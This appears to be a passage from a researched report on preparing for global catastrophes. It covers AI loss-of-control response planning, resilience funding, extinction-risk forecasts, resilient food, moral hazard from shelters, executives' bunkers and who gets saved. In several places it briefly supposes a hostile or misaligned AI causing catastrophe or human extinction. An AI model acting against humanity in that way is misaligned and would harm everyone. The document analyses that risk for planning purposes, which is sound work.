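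Responding to a loss of control was especially demanding. Some scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. A government with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of 12 independent tasks would have only a 28 per cent chance of succeeding at all of them. Biological attacks called for far fewer capabilities, and existing institutions could handle part of the response to both biological attacks and cyberattacks.

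Mengesha and colleagues stress that their results are only illustrative. They rated just 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, with no more than two people rating each. Their criticism of British planning is better supported. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks judged less likely than one in 100,000 a year. An unfamiliar AI disaster could easily be excluded on both grounds. Planning for one expected disaster can also go wrong. Influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19 that people could spread without symptoms.

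### What "AI resilience" money pays for

Funders use "resilience" more broadly than most people who plan for survival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term to resisting a shock before it happens, for example by screening orders for dangerous DNA, as well as to absorbing it, recovering and adapting. It describes current resilience work as "uneven and largely untested". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats resilience and incident response as research priorities, particularly where prevention is difficult.

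The largest pledge is from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, which plans to spend $25 billion in the coming years on AI resilience and on life sciences and curing disease. It has not said how it will divide the money. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Its four initial areas are biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. They do not include emergency food, shelters or plans for a shutdown.

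The foundation has also given $17.2 million to the part of SecureBio developing an early-warning system for pathogens. SecureBio argues that the world needs defences that do not rely on any one company's safeguards. It also tests AI models for biological risks, and says the grant will not influence its reports on OpenAI's models.

Some large commitments from AI companies are partly in their own products. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. The programme will start with American operators and later expand abroad, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the British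 government put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million more in credits and access to their models.

Other British programmes are smaller. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in all, for research on protecting infrastructure and social systems. The institute also runs a £5 million fund whose subjects include protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. ARIA, a government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme that uses AI to check the safety of critical systems. Its 2026 call offered £2 million to £3.5 million per team for work on cyber defence, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

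Most of this money is for stopping biological attacks and cyberattacks or detecting them early. The cybersecurity work could also support Gruetzemacher's first kind of resilience by making essential machinery harder for an AI system to seize. Much less of it would help people live through a long shutdown. Rivers and colleagues estimated that research and pilot plants for emergency foods would cost $30 million to $300 million, so the OpenAI Foundation's first round of resilience grants could have paid for a substantial start on that work.

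## Prevention or survival planning: priorities and perverse effects

A donor with $100 million could pay for pilot plants that make emergency food, diplomacy to prevent a nuclear war, or research on making AI safe. To choose, the donor would need to know how likely each disaster is and how much difference the money would make. Preparing to survive a disaster might also make people less careful to avoid it.

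### The arithmetic of layered defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express their three layers of defence as a formula:

*p = c × g × e*

Here *p* is the chance that a danger causes human extinction within some period, *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone.

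Suppose *c* is 10 per cent, *g* is 50 per cent and *e* is 2 per cent. The chance of extinction is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02, or one in 1,000. Halving any of the three factors lowers it to one in 2,000. But a cut of one percentage point matters more for a small factor than for a large one. Lowering *c* from 10 to 9 per cent reduces the risk by a tenth, while lowering *e* from 2 to 1 per cent halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how often they could halve each factor.

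A factor close to 100 per cent may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, the catastrophe would almost certainly be global, so the money should go towards deflecting asteroids or surviving the impact. For a hostile superintelligence, the last factor might be close to 100 per cent, which would favour spending on the first two.

The formula leaves out prices. If halving *c* through diplomacy cost $10 billion and halving *e* through research on survival cost $200 million, the research would achieve the same reduction in extinction risk for a fiftieth of the money. The next halving would probably cost more, since planners would have used up the cheapest options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore favour spreading a large budget over all three layers. A small budget might be best spent on a single option, because the money could run out before another option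 became better.

The formula also measures only extinction risk. Suppose the global catastrophe in the example would kill 5 billion of today's 8.2 billion people. Halving *c* would save about 125 million lives on average, but halving *e* would save only about 1.6 million, because it helps only in the rare cases where everyone would otherwise die. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore strongly prefer prevention, or measures such as resilient food that could prevent mass deaths.

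Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model how the layers affect one another. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one such effect, in which prevention can lower the total risk but leave catastrophes that are harder to survive on average. Suppose that, out of 1,000 possible futures, 90 contain a catastrophe from which people recover and 10 contain an existential one, from which they do not. If prevention stops 60 of the first kind and 2 of the second, the number of existential catastrophes falls from 10 to 8, but their share of all catastrophes rises from 10 to 21 per cent.

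### How likely each danger is

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord judged the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century to be one in ten from misaligned AI and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament for experts on particular dangers and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. In the tournament, catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

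| Group | Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Experts | Nuclear war | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Superforecasters | AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The last column divides one median by another to give a rough estimate of *e*. The two groups disagreed about which danger was more likely to cause a catastrophe, but both thought an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone. Individual answers varied enormously. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts for extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

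Later surveys have not narrowed the range. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent when the audience at a Harvard event was asked a similar question beforehand. People who choose to attend such events are probably more worried than most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes estimates of 20 per cent from Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, though both were speaking of catastrophe more loosely.

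The most useful recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about different rates of AI progress. The median expert saw a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With rapid progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15 per cent.

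Estimates for nuclear war conflict too. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) uses a figure from earlier research of about 0.3 per cent a year for a full-scale war. If that rate held, the chance of such a war by 2100 would be about 21 per cent. The superforecasters' 4 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe corresponds to about 0.05 per cent a year. Wars that killed less than a tenth of humanity could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

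Argument has done little to settle these differences. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the tournament changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent.

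Waiting will not settle much either, because nobody could check the forecasts after extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence for the sceptics. They put the chance that humanity reaches 2100 safely at 99.88 per cent, against the worried group's 80 per cent, so that outcome is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' view.

The tournament's short-term questions help only a little in judging which group to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on MATH, a test of mathematical problems, experts had given the actual result a probability of 21.4 per cent and superforecasters 9.3 per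 cent. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that depend on slow progress, but someone can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right that it will not kill people.

The wording of a question also changes the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of asking when machines could do human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This objection is about what deserves attention and would not make the estimates wrong.

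A planner can reasonably conclude from these numbers that neither danger is negligible, but the numbers are much too unreliable to justify spending exactly three times as much on one as on the other.

### What emergency food would buy

Denkenberger and Pearce estimated the value of preparing the United States to make food without sunlight. They gave a full-scale nuclear war about a 20 per cent chance of causing mass starvation there. With a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of such a war, the yearly chance of famine was 0.06 per cent. If the famine killed 100 million Americans, the average toll would be 60,000 deaths a year, or 1.2 million over 20 years. A $100 million programme that prevented a tenth of those deaths would cost about $830 per life saved. The death toll and the programme's effect are invented here, but the example shows why such work can look cheap even if its chance of success is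 small.

The most ambitious model is in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), which compares resilient food with AI safety research by how much of humanity's long-term potential each dollar would preserve. One version of the model relies partly on a survey of researchers, and Sandberg, a philosopher, chose the inputs for the other. These are the averages for a war between the United States and Russia.

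| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years that the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's potential that the war would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would avert | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a rough idea of the benefit:

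*survey version: 0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 = 1.5 per cent of humanity's potential*

*Sandberg's version: 0.005 × 75 × 0.07 × 0.20 = 0.5 per cent*

Each version of the full model also included smaller food shortages and ran 32,000 times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The AI part of the model included the assumptions that about 500 researchers would eventually work on safety, that doubling their work would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes, and that each extra researcher would cost $6 million over a career.

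In the model, the next dollar spent on resilient food was 100 to 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar added to AI safety research that already had $3 billion. By the hundred-millionth dollar, the advantage had shrunk to between three and six times, and the probability that food was the better choice was 84 per cent in the survey version and 93 per cent in Sandberg's.

Those percentages cover only uncertainty about the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues say that doubts about the model, and about whether the far future can be predicted, greatly reduce their confidence. Only 8 of the 32 researchers they surveyed replied. Two of the eight co-wrote the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED, which could gain funding from a favourable result.

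Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, gave *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. The harshest reviewer objected that the paper compared resilient food with AI safety instead of with doing nothing, so a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for AI research. The same reviewer criticised the paper for not discounting future costs and benefits, and called it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could avert some 40 per cent of a nuclear war's long-term impact. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low, and said they had wanted to attract new money to resilient food, not take it from AI safety.

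The 42 per cent figure for lost potential is at least as doubtful. It includes the risk that civilisation never recovers or recovers with worse values, but superforecasters' answers imply that only about 2 per cent of nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction. Replacing 42 per cent with 2 per cent would reduce the benefit in the survey version's nuclear calculation to about a twentieth.

The comparison with AI is also dated. The model's inputs imply roughly a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. If the true chance were about 20 per cent, as Bengio's estimate might suggest, food's advantage at the hundred-millionth dollar would almost disappear in Sandberg's version of the model. Advanced AI could also make today's food plans obsolete well before their 75 years were up, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology.

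The case for spending the first few million dollars is stronger because it does not depend on that money doing more good than AI research. Telling governments which foods they could produce and testing a few methods would cost little, and would also help after a volcanic eruption or several bad harvests at once.

### The Cold War dispute over civil defence

Moral hazard is the tendency of people protected from a danger to do less to avoid it. Just as a fully insured driver may park less carefully, a president who expects most citizens to survive a war may be less careful in bargaining. Americans argued for three decades about whether shelters would have that effect.

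The shelter campaign took off after President Kennedy's speech of 25 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* judges that officials were always keener on civil defence than the public was. The best-known advocate of civil defence, the physicist and nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, argued in Time magazine that it could save millions of lives. He also thought it would strengthen American resolve. A threat to fight over Berlin was hard to believe if the war would kill most Americans, and the Soviet Union could therefore push harder.

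The biologist Barry Commoner told the magazine that "there is no way out through a shelter program". Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought a shelter programme would be prudent but feared that basement and backyard shelters would be obsolete before builders could finish them.

The argument revived in 1974, when the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced plans for much more accurate missiles. These could destroy military targets with smaller explosions, so a limited nuclear war might kill fewer civilians. That September, he told a Senate committee that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks by assuming they would cause massive civilian casualties. The low casualty estimates behind this view assumed that people near the targets would make good use of shelters. In *Civil defense in limited war*, Broyles, Wigner and Drell (1976) debated what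 the prospect of limited war meant for shelters. Drell, a physicist who worked on arms control, warned that the low estimates made limited nuclear war seem acceptable.

The critics' best evidence is that officials used casualty figures that depended on shelters to argue that a nuclear attack was a realistic possibility. But this does not show that any president came closer to ordering one.

In the mid-1970s, according to OTA, the government also began planning to evacuate cities during a severe crisis. Critics feared that the Soviet Union would see an evacuation as preparation for a first strike, because a government about to attack would want its people out of reach of retaliation. Soviet leaders might then attack before the cities were empty. Groups of physicians campaigned against the plans, which they said encouraged a false belief that people could survive a nuclear war. Other analysts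 replied that frightened people would leave the cities anyway, so officials might as well plan routes and reception centres.

President Reagan proposed a $4.2 billion programme of evacuation plans and shelters in 1982. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that the United States should do at least that much. It warned that superior Soviet civil defence might persuade Moscow that it could attack and survive, and claimed that similar levels of protection on both sides would make war less likely. But that warning depends on the main point made by critics of civil defence, that protection can embolden a government. If shelters could make Soviet leaders more willing to attack, they could do the same to American leaders, and both governments might take more risks if they expected to survive.

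Advocates of civil defence had better evidence on lives saved. American government studies repeatedly found that civil defence could save tens of millions of people in an attack, but those studies mostly counted deaths from blast and fallout, not famine.

Neither side had good evidence about how shelters affect the likelihood of war. The United States never built the full system, so nobody could observe how its leaders would have behaved with one. Switzerland and Finland have shelter places for most of their people and have not become aggressive, but neither has nuclear weapons.

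### When extra risk cancels the benefit

The average number of deaths to expect from a war is the chance of the war multiplied by the number it would kill. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a war that would kill 100 million people, which gives an average of 10 million. Shelters that cut deaths by 20 per cent would lower the average to 8 million. If they also made war 25 per cent more likely, raising the chance to 12.5 per cent, the average would return to 10 million:

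*0.125 × 80 million = 10 million*

For a measure that cuts deaths by a share *r*, the increase in the chance of war that cancels the benefit is:

*break-even increase = r ÷ (1 − r)*

A measure that halved deaths in a nuclear war would be worthwhile unless it doubled the chance of war. One that cut deaths by 5 per cent would do net harm if it made war 5.3 per cent more likely.

The answer also depends on whose deaths the calculation includes. Suppose the war kills 100 million people in the country with the shelters and causes a famine that kills another billion abroad. The shelters save 20 million lives, which is 20 per cent of the deaths at home but only 1.8 per cent of the total. An increase of 1.9 per cent in the chance of war would cancel the benefit for the world as a whole. A government that considered only its own citizens could therefore build shelters that made humanity less safe.

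Resilient food has a better ratio because famine could kill far more people than the explosions would. Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate its moral hazard from the response to the discovery of nuclear winter, which raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals shrank by about 20 per cent during the rest of the Cold War, which they think reduced the potential damage by about 10 per cent. A 1,000 per cent increase in expected harm had therefore produced a 10 per cent response, a ratio of 0.01. They concluded that moral hazard might cancel about 1 per cent of the benefit of resilient food, and used averages of 4 per cent in the survey version and 0.4 per cent in Sandberg's.

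This is weak evidence because it comes from a single episode with many other causes, including the Soviet Union's money troubles, and because it measures the size of arsenals, whereas the danger is that leaders might become more willing to fight. Still, if resilient food cut deaths by 30 per cent, war would have to become 43 per cent more likely to cancel the benefit. Leaders in a crisis would probably give little thought to whether people in distant countries could grow seaweed for food, but they might think much harder about shelters for their own families.

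### AI developers who own bunkers

An AI developer's private bunker is an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose the bunker would save 100 people in a disaster that would otherwise kill all 8.2 billion. That reduces the death toll by about one part in 82 million. If owning the bunker increased the developer's chance of causing the disaster by a larger proportion than that, it would do more harm than good.

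Moral hazard depends on how much protection a bunker's owner expects. A developer might think a new system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and be willing to accept a 5 per cent chance of dying. Without a bunker, the developer would not release the system. If the developer believed a bunker would halve the danger, the perceived personal risk would drop to 5 per cent and the release could go ahead. The bunker might be useless against a hostile AI system, but the developer would learn this only after the release.

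There is no good evidence that bunkers influence such decisions. A developer would also have friends, colleagues and a company to lose, and competition with other developers probably matters much more than a private shelter. Buying a bunker might even show that someone takes the danger seriously. But if a developer privately prepares for a disaster while telling the public that the risk is small, people have good reason to ask what the developer really believes.

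Public preparation would protect far more people, but it could also become an excuse to develop AI faster. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought an AI catastrophe five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If governments accepted rapid progress because they had better food stores, medicines and manual controls, when they would otherwise have insisted on slow progress, those preparations would have to prevent 80 per cent of the deaths in a catastrophe to keep the expected death toll the same.

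## Who would be saved, and who decides

People can get a place in a shelter by buying one, by holding an office that comes with one, or by living somewhere that provides places for every resident. Private bunkers attract the most attention, partly because several people linked to them run AI companies.

### What technology executives have built or bought

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has the best-documented shelter. In December 2023, Wired magazine described his 1,400-acre ranch on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, based on planning documents and interviews. According to TIME's summary of that report, the ranch includes a 5,000-square-foot (about 465-square-metre) underground shelter with its own energy and food supplies and a concrete-filled metal door. Wired put the cost of the whole compound, including land, at more than $270 million.

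The shelter's purpose was not clear from the planning documents. Zuckerberg's spokesperson told TIME that Kauai County encourages homeowners to build shelters, and the county has long given tax breaks for hurricane-resistant rooms. Smith (2024) reported in Fortune that Zuckerberg called it "a little shelter" and compared it to a basement. Kauai gets severe hurricanes, so the explanation is plausible, although the shelter is more than twice the size of the average American family home. The claim that it is a "vast underground city" comes from anonymous workers who were guessing.

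Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 after spending 12 days in the country, although applicants normally needed more than 1,300 days over five years (RNZ, 2017). RTÉ reports that Thiel told Sam Altman of a plan to escape there by private jet after a disaster, and describes the complex he hoped to build as "bunker-like". But the planning application was for a luxury lodge for up to 30 guests, with a meditation building and a covering of tussock and shrubs, according to RNZ's *US billionaire Peter Thiel ‘abandons’ Lake Wānaka lodge build* (2024). The local council refused permission, a court rejected the appeal, and Thiel's company did not pursue the case further. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door*, reports that Thiel moved with his family to Buenos Aires in mid-2026.

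The evidence for Altman's stockpile is his own statement to The New Yorker in 2016 that he had "guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water", gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, presents these as insurance against an AI disaster. But potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, so it would be more useful after a nuclear attack.

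Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." The quote is from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees. According to Fortune (2025), Sutskever expected governments to want the technology badly enough to endanger the people who had made it. He added that entering the bunker would be optional. The bunker was therefore meant to protect researchers from other people, a more realistic aim than protecting them from a superintelligence. Neither source reports that OpenAI built it.

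Der Spiegel returned to the subject in November 2026. According to Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), the article mostly covered the same ranch, the same 2016 interview and Thiel's property abroad, but also reported that AI developers are modelling large technological failures, including a cyberattack that disables banks, the internet, power stations and water supplies at once. That work could also help the public if the companies shared it. Such coverage can present old remarks as news. For example, another Russian report on the article, РБК's *Техномиллиардеры Цукерберг, Альтман и Маск готовятся к возможному концу цивилизации из-за ИИ* (2026), describes Altman's stockpiling in the present tense.

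### Whether it is fair to buy a way out

Harrison Dupré complains that the billionaires driving AI forward have all the property, passports and guns they might need to survive the consequences of their own actions. Douglas Rushkoff, a media critic whom several billionaires consulted about their bunkers, makes a similar charge in *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*. He writes that they now see technology as a means of "escape from the rest of us".

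Both complaints rest on the familiar moral rule that people who profit from exposing others to a danger should not leave them to face it alone. The rule applies even if a bunker does not make its owner more reckless and would not protect against a hostile AI system. But it applies only to people who helped create the danger, and a retired dentist who buys a place in a converted missile silo has done nothing to make an AI disaster more likely.

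But closing an executive's bunker would not save anyone else. The objection is more persuasive as a reason for such people to help pay for everyone's protection. Swiss developers who don't build shelters already pay 1,400 francs for each missing place, and a government could similarly charge AI companies for emergency food or backup water supplies.

Defenders of private bunkers can reply that people who spend their own money on a shelter harm nobody. If Zuckerberg had spent the money on a yacht, his neighbours would be no safer. This is a good reply in ordinary times, when concrete and tinned food are plentiful, but a weaker one in a crisis, when a private buyer may be competing with hospitals for antibiotics or with farmers for diesel. A large estate can also affect people with older claims to the land, as Zuckerberg's has on Kauai.

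Another defence is that private refuges might keep useful groups alive. Thiel's lodge would have housed up to 30 guests and 30 staff, fewer than the 98 people in the smallest crews that survived every simulated space voyage. Its guests would have been there because Thiel invited them, not because they could farm or deliver babies. The gardeners, cooks and mechanics might have been more useful, but they would have had families outside. TIME reports that some rich survivalists have asked Rushkoff how to guard their food. An owner who relied on armed guards would have to give them a reason to keep obeying after money had lost its value. A private refuge could be designed to help humanity recover, with enough people and carefully chosen skills, but none of the executives' reported plans fits that description.

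### Places reserved for officials

Governments also protect the people most responsible for a danger. They provide bunkers for leaders who can order a nuclear strike, but not for most of the citizens who would suffer the retaliation. The usual justification is that somebody must be able to negotiate a ceasefire, command the armed forces and organise relief.

That argument justifies sheltering officials because of the work they would do afterwards. It applies at least as strongly to the engineers who keep the water running as to most legislators. It gives officials' relatives no special claim, though officials may refuse to go without them. Earl Warren, the US chief justice in the 1950s and 1960s, is said to have handed back his pass to a government shelter because there was none for his wife.

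### The quarrel at the shelter door

In August 1961, during the American shelter campaign, *Time* magazine published an article headed "Gun Thy Neighbor?" in which a man in a Chicago suburb said he would mount a machine gun at the hatch of his shelter to keep his neighbours out. L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest, argued in the Catholic magazine *America* that a family already inside could treat people who tried to break in as attackers and drive them off by force. He held that giving up one's place to a stranger might be heroic but was not a duty. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, answered that the people most needed after a war would be those least likely to build a shelter with no room for a neighbour.

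McHugh's argument is strongest if letting anyone else in would kill the family, but in a fallout shelter it often wouldn't. If a family of four with food and water for 14 days lets in two neighbours, the supplies will last just over nine days. By then, even in a badly contaminated area, the dose rate outside might have fallen to about 1.5 rad an hour, compared with 0.9 after two weeks. Someone could go out briefly for water, and healthy adults could manage several days without food. Air might be a tighter limit in a small, sealed room. In a refuge stocked for five years, by contrast, two extra people for every four would use up the food 20 months early, possibly before farming had recovered.

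The same dispute arose between communities. A civil defence official in Las Vegas proposed a militia of 5,000 men to turn back refugees from southern California.

Private shelters also favoured people with houses and gardens. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, then Kennedy's ambassador to India, complained that a draft government booklet on home shelters would save Republicans and sacrifice Democrats, because it offered so little to people in crowded city housing. Public shelters partly answer that complaint. Switzerland has shelter places for nearly all its residents, so a Swiss family has much less reason to keep its neighbours out. But a right based on residence excludes people in other countries, and even a rich country could not give everyone a place in a refuge stocked for years.

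### Choosing who would restart humanity

A lottery among all 8.2 billion people alive for 150 places in a refuge would give each person about a one in 55 million chance. Everyone would have an equal chance, but the group selected might not include a doctor.

An American court faced a similar problem in 1842. After the ship *William Brown* sank, the crew of an overloaded lifeboat had thrown more than a dozen passengers into the sea. At one sailor's trial, the judge said the crew could keep the sailors they needed to handle the boat, but the other sailors had no right to save themselves ahead of passengers. He said people with equal claims should have drawn lots. The jury convicted the sailor of manslaughter.

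A refuge could follow the same rule. Its planners might reserve 30 places for doctors, midwives, farmers and mechanics, chosen by lot from qualified volunteers, and fill the other 120 by a general lottery. The list of reserved occupations would have to be short and public, because almost any preference can be presented as a need. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which patients would use a few artificial kidneys. Its members considered income, education, marriage and churchgoing, and critics accused them of rewarding people like themselves. Congress later made such choices largely unnecessary by paying for treatment for almost everyone who needed it, but a refuge with 150 places could not admit everyone.

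Age and fertility are hard criteria to apply fairly. A group that must repopulate the Earth needs people who can have children, but a 60-year-old midwife might save more lives than a healthy couple of 25 would add by having children. Genetic screening could reduce inherited disease in a small population, but it could also lead planners to exclude disabled people whose skills the group needed. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century under laws meant to improve the population, which is good reason to distrust officials who claim to know who should reproduce.

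The risk of coercion would continue inside the refuge. In one of the simulations of small populations, women needed an average of about 2.7 children each for the population to avoid eventual extinction. If a third of the women in a refuge had none, the others would need about four each. Leaders who believed that humanity depended on those births might put great pressure on women who refused. Planners could reduce the pressure by starting with more people and more women, and by accepting only volunteers who knew what the plan involved. But volunteers can change their minds, and children born in the refuge would not have agreed to the plan. From the start, the rules would have to include a right to refuse pregnancy, even if that lowered the chance of recovery.

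Jebari's plan to replace the occupants every year or so would make the selection less final. Over 50 years, 7,500 people could each serve for a year, and planners could correct a bad selection rule before the next group entered. Those inside when disaster struck would be there partly by luck. Hanson would prefer hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers as occupants, but a sealed refuge would take them away from the land on which they practise their skills.

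### Hardin's lifeboat

In a 1974 essay against food aid, the biologist Garrett Hardin compared a rich country to a lifeboat and the world's poor to swimmers around it. The boat carries 50 people and has room for 60, and another 100 are in the water. If those in the boat take everyone aboard, it sinks and all 150 drown. If they take ten, they lose their safety margin and still have to choose which ten. Hardin thought they should admit nobody, and that anyone who felt guilty could give up a seat. He expected food aid to increase the number of poor people and make the next famine worse.

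The biologists William Murdoch and Allan Oaten replied to Hardin that birth rates tend to fall as poor people become more secure. The world's population has doubled since 1974, yet famines have killed far fewer people than in earlier decades, so Hardin was a poor guide to peacetime aid. A 1975 argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill is more useful for a nuclear winter. She argued that on a lifeboat with enough supplies for everyone, anyone who withholds food from others kills them without justification. When there isn't enough for everyone, some people will die whatever anyone does, and the question is how to choose fairly who survives.

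Xia's famine estimates suggest that careful sharing could keep everyone alive after every war the team modelled except the largest. Any starvation after those smaller wars would result largely from how people distributed food, and O'Neill's charge would apply. After the largest war, food would run short however people shared it, and Hardin's picture would be closer to the truth unless new kinds of food made up the shortfall. That is an ethical reason to develop those foods before a war.

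### Who goes hungry when trade stops

Whether people survived a famine caused by a trade collapse would depend mainly on where they lived and what they could pay. Even a small nuclear war between India and Pakistan could deprive Somalia of most of its wheat, while exporters such as the United States would lose very little. The fairness objection to private bunkers therefore applies to countries too. Nuclear-armed states create the danger, and people in countries that have never had nuclear weapons could starve because of it.

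Prices would do the same within countries. If food prices tripled, a family that normally spent a tenth of its income on food would need three-tenths to buy the same amount. A family that normally spent half could buy only two-thirds of its usual amount, even if it spent its whole income. The economist Amartya Sen showed that people have starved in famines when there was food nearby because they could no longer afford it.

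People can also get enough calories and still fall ill for lack of protein, vitamins or minerals. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* cites research suggesting that emergency foods could supply these nutrients. It also cites a 2025 study of malnutrition in low-income regions, in which Asal and colleagues warn that poorer countries may not get enough of these foods without continued trade and significant aid. A plan that produces enough food for the world on average could therefore still fail the people most likely to starve. Denkenberger, one of the leading supporters of emergency food, co-wrote the 2025 study.

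### Whether a well-fed island may close its borders

During an epidemic, an island can close its borders to travellers and still send food abroad. It can also safely admit a few people at a time by quarantining them. A temporary closure that applies equally to rich and poor is therefore fairly easy to defend.

Famine is a harder case. In the worst nuclear winter, New Zealand might have enough food for about 4 million more people. Admitting all 4 million would leave nothing spare for a bad harvest, but admitting 2 million would still leave everyone with nearly 2,900 kilocalories a day, well above the 2,200 they would need. Hardin was right that a safety margin matters, particularly when estimates of New Zealand's crop losses vary so widely, but that justifies keeping only part of the surplus.

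Sending food abroad would usually be better than admitting large numbers of people. Australia's estimated surplus could feed 85 million people, more than three times its population, but the country could not quickly house that many. A government could also cut exports if the next harvest failed, but it could not decently expel people it had already admitted. If ships or fuel ran out, though, people refused entry might starve. New Zealand would have particular duties to the people of the Cook Islands, Niue and Tokelau, who are already its citizens.

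Some countries already offer entry at a price. Osmonbekov reports that Argentina plans to sell citizenship, possibly for a donation of about $500,000 or the purchase of $1 million in government bonds. One adviser quoted in the report compares a second citizenship to fire insurance. Argentine citizenship might protect buyers well, since the country could have a large food surplus even after the worst nuclear war. But a country that had sold places to distant millionaires would find it hard to claim that it had no room for hungry neighbours.

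### Who has a say

New Zealand's treatment of Thiel shows how public control can both work and fail. Planning law gave objectors a hearing, and the lodge was never built. Yet the court criticised the council for meeting Thiel's company without telling the opponents, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Lodge's fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails*. His citizenship received much less scrutiny. A minister approved it under a law that allows exceptions in the public interest but doesn't define "public interest". When an MP asked for an investigation, the Office of the Auditor-General replied in *Decision to grant Peter Thiel citizenship* (2017) that officials had recommended approval and that the remaining questions of policy and law were mostly outside its authority. The government at first refused to reveal how many days he had spent in the country, citing his privacy, and RNZ had to complain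 to the Ombudsman.

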